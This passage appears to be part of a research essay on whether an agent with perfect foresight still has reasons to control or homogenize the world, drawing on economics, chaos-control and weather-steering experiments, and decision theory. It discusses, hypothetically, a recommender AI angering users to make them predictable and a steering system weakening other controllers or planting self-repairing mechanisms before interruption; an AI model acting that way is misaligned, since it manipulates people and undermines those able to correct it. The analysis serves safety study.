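Producers and consumers each gain 25, but the scheme loses 100. *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices* (Newbery and Stiglitz, 1982) gives the general argument that, under the standard assumptions, moving a competitive market away from its equilibrium always makes someone worse off. An agent with good foresight therefore has a reason to keep variation that occurs anyway, but not to create more for the general good. It might still profit from creating variation if others bore the loss.

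Newbery and Stiglitz also found cases in which stabilizing prices makes both producers and consumers worse off. These cases require an outside source of variation, such as the weather, and people who dislike risk but can't fully insure against it. A regulator that suppresses variation in one place can then increase it in another. Suppose that buyers always spend 120 on a crop, and that the harvest is either 80 or 120 units. The price is 1.5 after the poor harvest and 1 after the good one, so farmers earn 120 either way. If a government uses stored grain to hold the price at 1.2, farmers' income varies with the harvest, from 96 in the bad year to 144 in the good one. Farmers may then grow less, which can leave consumers worse off too.

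Foresight doesn't always make variation profitable, because payoffs can also be concave, so that variation lowers their average. Consider a pumping station that must remove all the rain that falls on a town, at a cost of r²/2 for r units of rain. Steady rain of 10 units costs 50 each time. Rain that is equally likely to be 5 or 15 units costs 62.5 on average, even with a perfect forecast. The numbers are the same as in Oi's example, but here they are costs, and the station has to pump whatever falls, whereas the firm could choose how much to respond to each price. An agent in the station's position would still pay up to 12.5 each time for steady rain.

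Risk aversion can also outweigh the gain. The firm with foresight earns more on average, but its profit swings between 12.5 and 112.5. If the owner had nothing else to live on and valued every doubling of profit equally, this gamble would be worth only as much as a guaranteed profit of 37.5, so the owner would prefer a steady price and a profit of 50. A large agent might have less to fear, since the swings would mostly cancel out across a hundred independent markets of this kind. They would not cancel out if one event, such as a war, moved all the prices together.

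### Other reasons to clear things away

An agent that has no need to simplify the world may still have reasons to take it apart. It may have a use for the materials. Sotala quotes the warning that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A system that could predict a forest perfectly might still clear it for the land, and good predictions might even make this easier by showing who would object.

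Oi's argument applies only to variation that an agent can profit from. Profiting from changing steel prices gives a firm no reason to care how many species live in a meadow. A learning system's need for varied data might not lead it to protect people either. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* doubted that a flourishing human society would be the best possible source of novelty. If the system covers the meadow with solar panels to generate electricity, the land still becomes more uniform.

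## The view that feedback and small corrections replace both

A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that people deal with chaotic weather without relying on ever better forecasts. Forecasts help, but people have also developed ways to handle whatever weather comes. A superintelligence could likewise watch what happens and keep making small corrections.

The commenter's other example was pinball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. AI Impacts concludes that no player, human or machine, can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a machine would have to beat people through faster reactions. The commenter replied that expert players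 avoid much of the problem by keeping the ball where they can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table.

Another reply applied the same idea to a superintelligence that only answers questions. According to the reply, its owners should ask it for plans that work without predicting unpredictable things, rather than ask it for those predictions.

People deal with both weather and pinball through a mix of feedback and simplification. They cope with the weather partly by putting up buildings, and a pinball player who keeps the ball away from the disks makes its path less varied. But this simplification is local, as it is with the market roof.

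Others in the discussion made the stronger claim, close to von Neumann's, that chaotic systems are especially easy to steer. One commenter argued that anyone with even a tiny influence over a chaotic system could largely control it for as long as they liked, if they could measure and model it with high enough but finite precision.

### Holding a chaotic system with small adjustments

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published one of the earliest methods for doing this in 1990. As Liu, Huang and Lall explain in *Targeted adaptive chaos control of regimes and eddy strength* (2026), the method slightly changes one of the system's settings whenever the system happens to come close to an unstable periodic orbit. Such an orbit is a repeating path that the system would follow forever if it started exactly on it, but would leave after the slightest error.

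A standard formula for an insect population shows how the method works. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, next year's is

r × x × (1 − x)

With r = 3.9, the population varies chaotically from year to year. A population of 0.7436 would stay the same each year, but this equilibrium is unstable. A small deviation in one year becomes one about 1.9 times as large in the opposite direction the next. Suppose a manager can change r slightly, perhaps through the food supply.

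1. The manager waits until the population comes within 0.005 of 0.7436 by itself, which may take a hundred years or so.
2. The manager measures the deviation. If x is 0.7486, it is 0.005 too high.
3. For one year, the manager raises r by ten times the deviation, to 3.95. Next year's population is then 0.7434, almost exactly on target. With r left at 3.9, it would have been 0.7340.
4. The manager measures again every year and repeats the correction.

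The manager never has to change r by more than about 1.3% or forecast more than one year ahead. But the manager has to wait for the right moment, so the method doesn't help someone who faces an insect plague next summer.

### Control simulation experiments

A controller trying to prevent a storm can't wait for the atmosphere to drift into a convenient state. Researchers in Japan have therefore developed the control simulation experiment, which uses forecasts to decide when to push the atmosphere. These experiments, like all the other work on steering weather described below, take place in computer models.

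Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, introduced the design using Lorenz's model of convection, which has three variables. On a graph, the model's path looks like the two wings of a butterfly. It circles one wing for a while and then switches to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it on one wing. One run of the model stood in for nature, and the controller received only measurements of that run with random errors added. It then worked in a cycle:

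1. Combine the new measurements with the last forecast to estimate the current state.
2. Make an ensemble of forecasts, meaning several forecasts from slightly different starting points (here, three).
3. If none of the forecasts switches wings, wait for the next measurements.
4. If at least one does, compare it with a forecast that stays on the wing, and give nature a series of small pushes in the direction of the one that stays.
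5. Measure again and repeat.

The controller kept the model on one wing with pushes only about 3% as large as the typical measurement error. Pushes in random directions did not work, and larger pushes did not always help. A switch to the other wing takes about 2.3 circuits to develop, and control rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than 2.5 circuits but worked well with forecasts of four. Under control, the model moved about half as far in each time step as it did when left alone, which suggests that the pushes had drawn it into more stable regions, much as expert pinball players do with the ball.

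A controller can work with shorter forecasts if it chooses its pushes better. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the effectiveness of an intervention strategy*, tried model predictive control on the same model. This standard engineering method calculates the best series of pushes over the coming steps, applies only the first, and then recalculates. It succeeded more often than Miyoshi and Sun's method when pushes had to be small and forecasts were short.

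Timing also matters. A reply to *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* argued that control over unstable systems is powerful because they are so sensitive at the points where they cross from one pattern to another. Liu and colleagues found that a controller should act before the system reaches such a point. Their controller acted only when a measure of local instability was high enough. From a good starting point, it pushed at 201 of 2,000 time steps, almost always using less than 0.03% of the system's energy. Energy here is the square of size, so such a push is at most about 1.7% as large as the state. From a starting point near the boundary between the wings, the controller could at first find no effective push within its energy limit.

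### Removing extremes from a larger model

In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) moved to a model with 40 variables, which represent some weather quantity at 40 sites around a circle of latitude. Errors in this model double about every 2.1 days when model time is converted to real time in the usual way. The researchers ran the model for 100 simulated years and counted the 200 highest six-hour peaks as extreme events, about two a year. They then tried to prevent such events in new 100-year runs, using measurements every six hours and ensembles of ten forecasts.

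With forecasts of at least four days and large enough pushes at all 40 sites, the controller prevented nearly all the extremes. Even the weakest combination of short forecasts and small pushes prevented more than 40% of them. Forecasting more than four days ahead prevented few additional extremes and used more energy, because a longer forecast is more likely to include an extreme and so trigger a push.

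Nobody could push the real atmosphere everywhere at once. Mitsui, Kotsuki and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom–up approach for mitigating extreme events with limited intervention options*, therefore looked for a better way to use one or two sites at a time. When any of ten seven-day forecasts contains an extreme, their controller tests a push at each of the 40 sites in each of the ten forecasts, 400 forecasts in all. It picks the site whose worst result across the ten forecasts is mildest, and updates the choice every day.

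| Where the controller can push | Method | Extremes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 sites | Sun and colleagues | Nearly all |
| One fixed site, picked at random | Sun and colleagues | About 20% |
| The site where the forecast shows the extreme | Sun and colleagues | Just over 60% |
| Any one site, chosen by trying all 40 | Mitsui and colleagues | 94% |
| Up to two of the 11 sites around the forecast extreme | Mitsui and colleagues | 99.4% |

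Extra computing can therefore only partly make up for having few places to push. The 94% result took several times as much energy as Sun and colleagues' single-site method, and with equal energy the newer method did worse, at about 45%. At the setting that gave 94%, each push was a fifth as strong as the constant force that drives the whole model, which is not especially small.

Both methods still worked fairly well when the controller could observe only half the sites. But both assume that the forecasting model matches the simulated nature perfectly except for errors in the starting state. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the approach cannot work if the model fails to predict extremes.

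Miyoshi (2026), in *Harnessing the Butterfly Effect*, offers a theory of why this kind of control works. Weather forecasters regularly correct their models with new measurements so that the models keep following nature. Control reverses this by correcting nature so that it keeps following a model. Miyoshi argues that this makes control possible beyond the limit of prediction, because the controller can choose a path and keep nature close to it without working out where nature would otherwise have gone in two months.

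The symmetry between control and measurement has an exception that Miyoshi calls an apparent paradox. In the butterfly model, pushing only the variable z is enough to control the whole system, but measuring only z is not enough to track it. Measuring z fails because the two wings are mirror images with the same values of z, so an observer can't tell from z alone which wing the system is on.

### Steering a simulated hurricane

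The most realistic experiments so far use Aurora, a global AI weather model. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) propose redirecting destructive weather with small pushes days in advance. They tested the idea on three past events, simulating one round of cloud seeding at two or three places for each. In the simulations, the pushes moved Hurricane Sandy's track by about 322 km, made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C milder at its coldest, and cut the moisture carried by a 2022 storm system by about 5%.

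In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (2026), the push had moved the simulated Sandy only about 36 km from its original path after five days. Then the storm reached the region where the real Sandy had turned west towards New Jersey. The small offset sent it out to sea instead, and by the seventh day it was 361 km off its original path. Pushes at randomly chosen sites moved the storm by 98 km on average, so knowing where to push mattered a great deal.

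These pushes were small compared with a hurricane, but they warmed the lower air by 13 to 21°C within circles 300 km in radius, each larger in area than the United Kingdom. When the simulated seeding was closer to what real aircraft can achieve, Sandy moved by only 9 km. Aurora's training period also included Sandy, and nothing in the model's design requires it to obey physical laws such as the conservation of energy. Repeated smaller pushes might do better than a single large one, but the experiments did not test this.

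### How much information steering needs

A controller that uses little force still needs a steady supply of information. The data-rate theorem, which control theorists proved in several versions around 2000, gives the minimum rate. To stabilize an unstable system, a controller must receive more bits per second than the system's instabilities generate.

Suppose that an error doubles every second unless someone corrects it, and that the controller knows the error only to within a range of width w. One second later, the range is 2w wide. A one-bit message can tell the controller which half of the range contains the error, which brings the width back to w. At one bit per second the controller only breaks even, and any further disturbance tips the balance against it. If disturbances add d to the width every second, the width after each message is

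(2w + d) / 2 = w + d/2

This is larger than w, so the uncertainty grows without limit, and no controller can locate the error well enough to correct it. With two bits per second, the message divides the range by four instead of two, and the width settles at d/2.

Additional bits soon help very little. Just before each message, the range is 2d wide with two bits per second and about 1.33d wide with three. It never falls below d, because the controller has not yet measured the latest disturbance. Getting below d requires more frequent measurements.

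A system can have several independent errors, each of which multiplies by its own factor λ every second. The controller then needs

bits per second > the sum of log₂|λ| over every λ larger than 1 in size

For example, if three errors multiply by 4, 2 and ½ each second, the controller needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per second, since it needs none for the shrinking error.

The theorem in this form applies to linear systems, but small errors around a chosen path in a chaotic system behave in nearly the same way. In Sun and colleagues' 40-variable model, errors can grow in 13 independent directions, and they double no faster than every 2.1 days on average in any of them. Keeping the model near a chosen path should therefore take at most about 13 ÷ 2.1, or 6.2, bits per day, plus a margin for disturbances. The controller received far more than that, at 160 measurements a day. In the real atmosphere,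 errors can grow in vastly more ways.

Feedback has a great advantage over long-range forecasting when an error doubles every second. Predicting that error an hour ahead would require 3,600 extra bits of precision at the start, which no instrument could supply. A controller using feedback needs slightly more bits in total, but it can collect them one or two at a time. Abundant computing does not reduce the number of bits the controller needs, so a superintelligence with slow sensors, or a slow link to the machinery that acts on the system, would still lose control if the system were fast enough.

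### Lost contact and other controllers

Steering stops working when the controller loses contact with the system. An error that doubles every second grows about a thousandfold in ten seconds without correction. In the 40-variable weather model, the same growth takes about three weeks.

A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* found this mildly reassuring. The commenter reasoned that if, and it was "a big if", an AI system had to intervene again and again to influence a person because chaos in the person's mind would otherwise undo its work, a nature retreat would be enough to clear the influence.

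Feedback stops working when the controller is interrupted, whereas a roof over a market square keeps the rain off whether or not anyone is watching. A controller that expects interruptions therefore has a reason to simplify the world while it still can. One alternative suggested in the discussion is to leave behind something that repairs itself and keeps steering towards the original goal, much as someone going away for the winter can leave a thermostat on.

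The commenter also objected that a chaotic system may contain other controllers. If they have faster feedback, they can cancel a push with much less intelligence than designing it required. A push that doubles every second grows about a thousandfold if left alone for ten seconds. If another controller corrects the system every tenth of a second, the push grows by only about 7% before the correction arrives. The other controllers can also base their decisions on random numbers that the steering system cannot influence, which makes it hard for small pushes to add up.

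This objection applies more to people, companies and governments than to the weather, because they constantly correct their own affairs. They may also oppose being steered. Huang and colleagues note that redirecting storms could create winners and losers across national borders, and a country in a hurricane's new path might well resist. The commenter allowed that a push could still succeed if it reliably disabled the other controllers. That gives a steering system a reason to weaken anyone who can respond quickly, even if it has no reason to simplify the rest of the world.

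Another, more general objection from the discussion is that no agent can control more than it can predict. The experiments partly support this, since every controller relied on some forecast, and Miyoshi and Sun's method failed in the butterfly model when the forecasts were too short. But the forecasts covered only a few circuits or a few days, while the control lasted as long as the simulation, because feedback replaces long-range prediction with repeated short-range prediction.

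### Whether steering makes the world uniform

Steering can remove nearly all of a system's variety. The insect manager makes a chaotic population the same every year with changes of about 1% in r. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but stands upright and still if its support vibrates fast enough. In these cases, a controller that aims for uniformity can achieve it with small pushes, without building anything like a roof.

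Other targets remove less variety. Keeping the butterfly model on one wing rules out half its usual states, but the model still moves irregularly within the other half. Preventing extremes can remove even less. The 200 extreme events in Sun and colleagues' model occupy 200 of the 146,000 six-hour periods in a century, or about 0.14%. The entropy of whether a given period contains an extreme is only about 0.015 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss. The controller acts only when it forecasts an extreme, so its task doesn't require flattening the ordinary ups and downs of the weather. Sun and colleagues saw no harmful side effects in the model, but thought more realistic models would need careful checks.

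A controller can also restore variety that a system has lost. *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control* (2026) describes an experiment on an eight-variable version of the same weather model, which is mildly chaotic at its normal setting. Weakening the force that drives the model made it settle into a repeating cycle. The controller then brought it back close to its original chaotic behaviour.

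## Whether perfect foresight is worth as much as control

Even if prediction and control both required no resources, an agent would have a reason to prefer control whenever some states of the world suit it better than others. For example, a forecast of rain lets a walker take an umbrella, but most walkers would rather have a dry day.

*Sequential Decisions*, part of an online textbook by the computer scientists David Poole and Alan Mackworth, gives the walker these payoffs:

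| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 20 | 70 |
| Leave it at home | 100 | 0 |

It rains on 30% of days. Without a forecast, the walker does best to leave the umbrella at home every day, which gives an average payoff of 70. An ordinary forecast, which is often wrong, raises this to 77. With a perfect forecast, the walker takes the umbrella only on wet days and averages 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. A walker who could control the weather would make every day dry and average 100.

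### The reason to control that remains

Let V(s) be the best payoff an agent can get once it knows that the state is s. For the walker, V is 100 on a dry day and 70 on a wet one. An agent with perfect foresight has to take the states as they come, so on average it gets E[V(s)], the average of V(s) weighted by how likely each state is. An agent with control picks the state, so it gets the largest value, max V(s). The reason to control that survives free and perfect prediction is therefore

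max V(s) − E[V(s)]

Perfect foresight is worth the average of what the agent can get in each state, while control is worth the largest of those amounts. The average is smaller unless all the amounts are the same, so foresight is worth as much as control only if the agent does equally well in every state that can occur.

*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (Ezawa, 2013) derives the values of foresight and control from the "value of evidence" for each state, which is the agent's expected payoff when it knows that state minus its expected payoff without knowing it. The value of foresight is the average of this quantity over all the states, and the value of control is its maximum.

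Ezawa's example is a space agency choosing where to send a landing craft. A successful landing is worth 100 on Venus and 50 on Mars. A failed one is worth −10 on Venus and 10 on Mars. The chance of success is 60% on either planet, so Venus is the better choice, with an expected payoff of 56. With perfect foresight, the agency would choose Venus if the landing was going to succeed and Mars if it was going to fail wherever it went, which raises the expected payoff to 64. If the agency could guarantee success, it would get 100. Foresight is therefore worth 8 and control 44, a difference of 36.

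These figures assume perfect foresight and perfect control. Matheson and Matheson (2005), in *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, warn that a perfect intervention can be worth a lot when a somewhat imperfect one is worth little. In the spacecraft example, a forecast that is right 80% of the time raises the expected payoff by only 0.4, because the gains from switching to Mars after correct forecasts of failure barely outweigh the losses from switching after false ones. If engineers instead raised the chance of success from 60% to 80%, the expected payoff would rise by 22.

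Ezawa also points out that entropy depends only on probabilities, not on what is at stake. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit whether it settles a bet or a war. An agent that cares about its payoff therefore has a reason to bring about the states in which it does best, but no direct reason to reduce the entropy of the world. Bringing about those states may or may not reduce entropy.

### Setting the price instead of predicting it

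In the earlier example of a firm facing a price of 5 or 15, the firm earned 62.5 on average when it saw each price before choosing its output. If it could fix the price at 15, it would earn 112.5 every time, which is 50 more than it averaged with foresight.

This is consistent with Oi's result that a firm with foresight earns more from a varying price than from a steady one, because Oi's firm cannot choose the price. It loses from stability when the price is held at its average, which removes the good periods along with the bad ones. A steady price of about 11.18 would bring the firm the same 62.5 as the varying price, and the firm would prefer any higher steady price, however good its forecasts are. Oi's result therefore gives an agent a reason to leave a price alone only if the agent can't choose the level at which to stabilize it.

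Risk aversion widens the gap in value between foresight and control. For an owner who values every doubling of profit equally, the varying price is worth the same as a guaranteed profit of 37.5. This owner would pay up to 75 to fix the price at 15, while an owner who cares only about average profit would pay up to 50.

Control can be worth a great deal even when foresight is worth nothing. *The Value of Information and Control*, from Poole and Mackworth's textbook, notes that information has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. The pumping station described earlier has to pump whatever rain falls, so a forecast doesn't help it, but fixing the rain at 5 units would cut its average cost from 62.5 to 12.5.

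### A real case: El Niño and American farms

El Niño and La Niña are the warm and cold phases of a climate cycle in the tropical Pacific that affects harvests far away. In a chapter of *Improving El Niño Forecasting*, edited by Weiher (2000), Andrew Solow and colleagues estimated what perfect predictions of the phase would be worth to American agriculture. They combined a model of crop growth with a model of the farm economy in which farmers choose what to plant after hearing the forecast. The predictions were worth $323 million a year on average, roughly 1–2% of farmers' net income.

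In the same study, an El Niño year left farmers and consumers about $2.5 billion worse off than a neutral year. Perfect prediction could not eliminate this loss, because farmers would still have to farm in bad weather. The study put the chance of El Niño in any year at 23%, so replacing every El Niño year with a neutral one would be worth about 0.23 × $2.5 billion, or $575 million a year. That is well above the value of perfect foresight, even without counting La Niña years, which another chapter of the collection found to be more damaging.

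The comparison probably understates the value of foresight in one respect. Solow and colleagues let farmers change only their choice of crops, and farmers who could also adjust their fertilizer and harvesting would gain more from a forecast. (The study also assumed that every farmer would respond as well as possible, which overstates the value of foresight.) As in Ashby's clock game, foresight is worth more to a regulator with more possible responses. A superintelligence would presumably have many more than a farmer, so the gap between foresight and control might be smaller for it.

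The best phase also depends on whose payoff V measures. For example, the mild El Niño winter of 1997–98 saved American energy users about $2.2 billion on heating.

### Controlling people to make them predictable

The value of control is the value of foresight plus the gap. In the spacecraft example, foresight is worth 8 and the gap is 36, so control is worth 44. An agent with perfect foresight can gain only the gap from control, so it no longer has any reason to change something just to make it predictable, though it may still want to change it for other reasons.

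*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses an AI system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. It suggests that emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. This is a small version of the worry about homogenizing the world, in which the system simplifies people.

Suppose a calm user wants to read about sport on a random half of days and music on the rest, and clicks on a post only if it's about the subject they want that day. An angry user clicks on a political post every day. A system that can't predict which subject the calm user wants gets a click on 50% of days, so it could double its clicks by making the user angry. A system with perfect foresight already gets a click from the calm user every day, so it would gain no clicks by making the user angry.

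Suppose the calm user is sometimes busy and clicks on only 80% of days, even when shown the right post. Making this user angry would raise the click rate from 80% to 100%, and no improvement in prediction would remove that gain. Better prediction removes the incentive to anger calm users only if calm users, once understood, are as profitable as angry ones.

Everitt and colleagues give a general test for this kind of incentive. They draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its payoff. Here the path runs from posts to opinions to clicks. The test does not depend on what the agent can observe, so giving the system better information about its users does not remove the path.

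The test shows whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. For a system with perfect foresight, the strength is the size of the gap. Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing the reward. A separate model estimates what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions, and the system is rewarded for those estimated clicks, so changing the user's opinions brings no reward.

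### Controls that destroy information

Poole and Mackworth's textbook also has an example in which control makes an agent worse off. The agent looks after a building and may receive a report that people are leaving. People leave when the alarm goes off, and either fire or tampering can set it off. The agent can check for smoke, which costs 20, and then decides whether to call the fire department, which costs 200. Failing to call when there is a fire costs 5,000.

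| What the agent knows or controls | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The original problem | −22.6 |
| Knows about tampering before deciding whether to call | −21.3 |
| Knows about tampering before both decisions | −20.9 |
| Controls tampering | −20.7 |
| Controls smoke without observing fire | −23.2 |
| Controls smoke and observes fire | −2.0 |

Tampering matters only because it makes the alarm misleading. An agent that knows about the tampering can correct for it, so guards who prevented all tampering would add only 0.2 to what perfect knowledge provides.

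An agent that controls smoke without observing fire loses 0.6. Clearing the smoke does nothing about the fire, and once the agent controls the smoke, it is no longer a sign of fire. The loss occurs because this version of the problem forces the agent to set the smoke one way or the other, when it would leave the smoke alone if it could.

If the agent can observe fire, it calls only when there is one. Its expected payoff is then −2.0, because each call subtracts 200 and fires occur 1% of the time. Controlling the smoke would not improve this. If the agent could prevent fires, its payoff would be zero. Perfect foresight about fire therefore raises the payoff by 20.6, compared with 22.6 for control.

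Ashby gave a general reason for keeping variety of this kind. He asked why the higher animals have sensitive skins and an instinct for curiosity, which bring in more variety than they immediately need. He answered that some variety threatens an organism and must be blocked, while some gives it information it can use to block the threats. A regulator should therefore take in as much of the useful kind as it can handle. An agent with limited foresight thus has reason to preserve much of the world's variety, because it may not know which details will turn out to be informative.

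Better prediction can weaken the case for preserving variety as well as the case for suppressing it. One reason to preserve variety is the information it carries, and an agent with perfect foresight doesn't need that information. For example, an agent that already knows about every fire learns nothing from the smoke, so it loses nothing by clearing it away.

### States that happen and states an agent brings about

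The formula for the gap assumes that a state is worth the same to the agent whether it happens by itself or the agent brings it about. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, explain when this is true. They define several values that are easy to confuse:

- The **value of clairvoyance** is the most a decision-maker should pay to observe a variable before deciding. This is the value of foresight.
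- The **value of do** is the most a decision-maker should pay to fix a variable at its best single value.
- The **value of control** is the most a decision-maker should pay an imaginary wizard to set how the variable depends on its causes.
- The **value of revelation** is the gain from learning that the variable has taken its best value by itself.

Income tax shows the difference between foresight and control. Being able to choose to pay no tax makes someone better off, but learning that they will pay none probably means they have lost their job. Someone with full control could also set a different tax for every level of income, which gives them more options than fixing the tax at one amount.

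The values of "do", control and revelation are equal if the variable has no causes in the model, or if its causes affect the payoff only through it. For example, if exposure to a disease harms health only by causing infection, preventing an infection is as good as finding that there isn't one.

Side effects can also make control worth less than it seems. Shachter and Heckerman mention the horror story in which a man wishes on a monkey's paw for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. A more ordinary example is a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. The formula gives the value of the upgrade without the new bugs. A system with very good foresight would be better at spotting such side effects before it acted, and in that respect better prediction makes control more attractive.

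### Why control need not mean uniformity

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out that fixing a variable at one value is never worth more than freely choosing its probability distribution, because the free choice includes the option of giving it the same value every time. A controller can therefore choose uniformity, but whether it does depends on how its payoff is structured.

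The walker's payoff depends on each day separately, and a dry day is always best. With control over the weather, the walker would abolish rain, making every day alike and cutting the entropy of the weather from 0.88 bits a day to zero. Similarly, if an agent's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from many places, and one state is best in all of them, full control gives the agent a reason to put every place in that state. In such cases, the gap in value between foresight and control gives even an agent with perfect foresight a reason to homogenize.

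Crops are different, because they need both rain and sun. Suppose a rainy day wets the soil but produces no growth. A sunny day on wet soil produces 10 units of growth and dries the soil, while a sunny day on dry soil produces nothing.

| Weather | Average growth per day | Entropy per day, if the farmer knows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always sunny | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always rainy | 0 | 0 bits |
| Decided by a daily coin toss | 2.5 | 1 bit |
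| Rain and sun on alternate days | 5 | 0 bits |

A farmer who controlled the weather would alternate rain and sun. This schedule has as many rainy days as the coin toss does on average, but with no uncertainty and twice the growth. Like the gardener's planned plot, the farmer's weather is both varied and predictable. The formula still works, but s has to stand for the weather over the whole season rather than on a single day.

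Engineers face the same choice when they run a process for profit instead of holding it at a fixed setting. *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (2015) asks whether the best long-run performance comes from the best steady state or from permanent change. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) describes a test. Suppose that one can give every state x a number S(x), a kind of stored value, so that at every step

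S(next state) − S(present state) ≤ cost of the step − cost per step of the best steady state

Any cycle returns the system to where it began, so the changes in S add up to zero. The average cost of the cycle therefore can't be lower than that of the best steady state, and the controller gains nothing from variation. Conversely, if no such S exists and the controller can move the system freely enough near the steady state, some cycle does strictly better than the best steady state.

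The farm fails the test. Growth counts as a negative cost, and the best steady weather produces no growth, so its cost is zero. Rain on dry soil requires S(wet) to be no higher than S(dry), while sun on wet soil requires S(dry) to be at least 10 lower than S(wet). These requirements contradict each other, so some varied schedule must beat constant weather.

*Analysis of Stability and Performance of Economic Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that in real applications the economically best way to operate often changes over time, and that research on periodic operation is growing as a result.

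But scheduling preserves only the variety that serves the agent's goals. A farmer who scheduled the weather would keep both rain and sun because the crops need them. Fog, frost and thunderstorms would disappear unless something else the farmer valued depended on them.

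## What prediction costs and what suppression costs

A farmer who could set the weather for nothing would schedule rain and sun to suit the crops. In practice, prediction and control both use up resources, and cheaper computing saves only some of them. In the market town, the costs might look like this:

| Cost | In the market town | What abundant computing does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: sensing | Weather stations, radar, satellites | Gets more out of the readings, but can't replace missing ones |
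| Prediction: computing | Running the forecast | Lowers it directly |
| Prediction: responding in time | Awnings, heaters and people to set them up | Gives earlier warning, but the awnings cost the same |
| Suppression: first intervention | Building the roof | Improves the design, but the roof still needs steel |
| Suppression: upkeep | Heating and repairs | Saves some fuel and finds faults sooner |
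| Suppression: side effects | Rain running off the roof floods the next street | Helps the town foresee them |
| Suppression: resistance | Neighbours object to the roof | Helps the town persuade or outmanoeuvre them |
| Suppression: lost output | Plant stalls sell less without sunshine | Almost nothing |

### The falling cost of a forecast

The cost of computing a weather forecast has fallen sharply, but the other costs of forecasting have not. Chantry (2023), of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), put the computing cost of one run at $90 for the centre's physics-based model and less than one cent for Pangu-Weather, a neural network. In the centre's billing units, the runs cost 180,000 and 0.3, a ratio of 600,000 to 1.

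Other comparisons show smaller savings. ECMWF (2025) reports that its AI system uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its physics-based model. CBS News reports that the AI model from NOAA, the American weather agency, needs 0.3% of the computing that the agency's older model needs.

These figures exclude the work of producing the training data and training the networks. ECMWF trained its network on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made partly with a physics-based model. Producing ERA5 took 15 billion billing units, or $7.4 million for the computing alone, as much as about 83,000 physics-based forecasts. In *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) estimate that over a year of use, including training, such networks consume between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than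 a physics-based model.

A neural network also needs to start from the current state of the atmosphere. In Gizmodo's *Europe’s New AI Weather Model Is Faster, Smarter, and Free*, Chantry explains that the physics-based process that combines observations into this starting state is vital for AI forecasts too. The observations are expensive. Congressional Research Service's *NOAA’s Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) Satellite Program and Issues for Congress* (2026) puts the lifetime cost of the next four American geostationary weather satellites at $11.9 billion, enough to pay for about 130 million physics-based forecasts at $90 each.

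NOAA plans to launch the last of these satellites in 2043. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the AI chip performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued until 2043, a dollar would buy nearly 900 times as much performance, but somebody would still have to build and launch the satellite.

More computing also brings diminishing returns. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, compared 159 climate models from five generations and found that the typical error fell by about 13.5% with each doubling of estimated computing. At that rate, halving the error takes 28 times as much computing. Scientists also improved the models' physics over the same period, so computing alone probably reduced the error by less.

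Faster computing leaves more time to respond. *AI for the Earth System* (Chantry, 2025) reports that AI cut the time needed to produce a forecast from about 30 minutes to about 3. The 27 minutes saved could matter a lot if a thunderstorm is an hour away, but they matter much less if the town needs two days to hire awnings.

### How much control an observation can buy

Sensing has a limit that no amount of computing removes. A controller can sometimes reduce a system's entropy without observing it, by taking an action that leads many different states to the same result. Let ΔH_open be the most entropy that blind action of this kind can remove, and let ΔH_closed be the amount that a controller removes when it observes the system first. I(X;C) is the information, in bits, that the controller gets about the system's state X. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved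 that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Each bit that the controller observes therefore allows it to remove at most one bit more than it could have removed blindly. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. The system starts with entropy H(X). After an observation, the controller's remaining uncertainty is H(X) − I(X;C) on average.
2. The controller then chooses an action. From that point on it has no further information, so the action can remove at most ΔH_open.
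3. The entropy that remains is at least H(X) − I(X;C) − ΔH_open for someone who knows what the controller observed. Anyone else is at least as uncertain.

Suppose a hall has 100 lamps, each equally likely to be on or off and independent of the others, so the lamps have 100 bits of entropy. The controller wants them all off, but each lamp has only a button that toggles it. Pressing buttons blindly doesn't reduce the entropy, since a toggled lamp is still as likely to be on as off. If sensors report the state of 30 lamps, the controller can turn those 30 off and remove 30 bits. It can't remove the other 70 bits, however much it computes, because no calculation on the readings adds information about lamps they don't cover.

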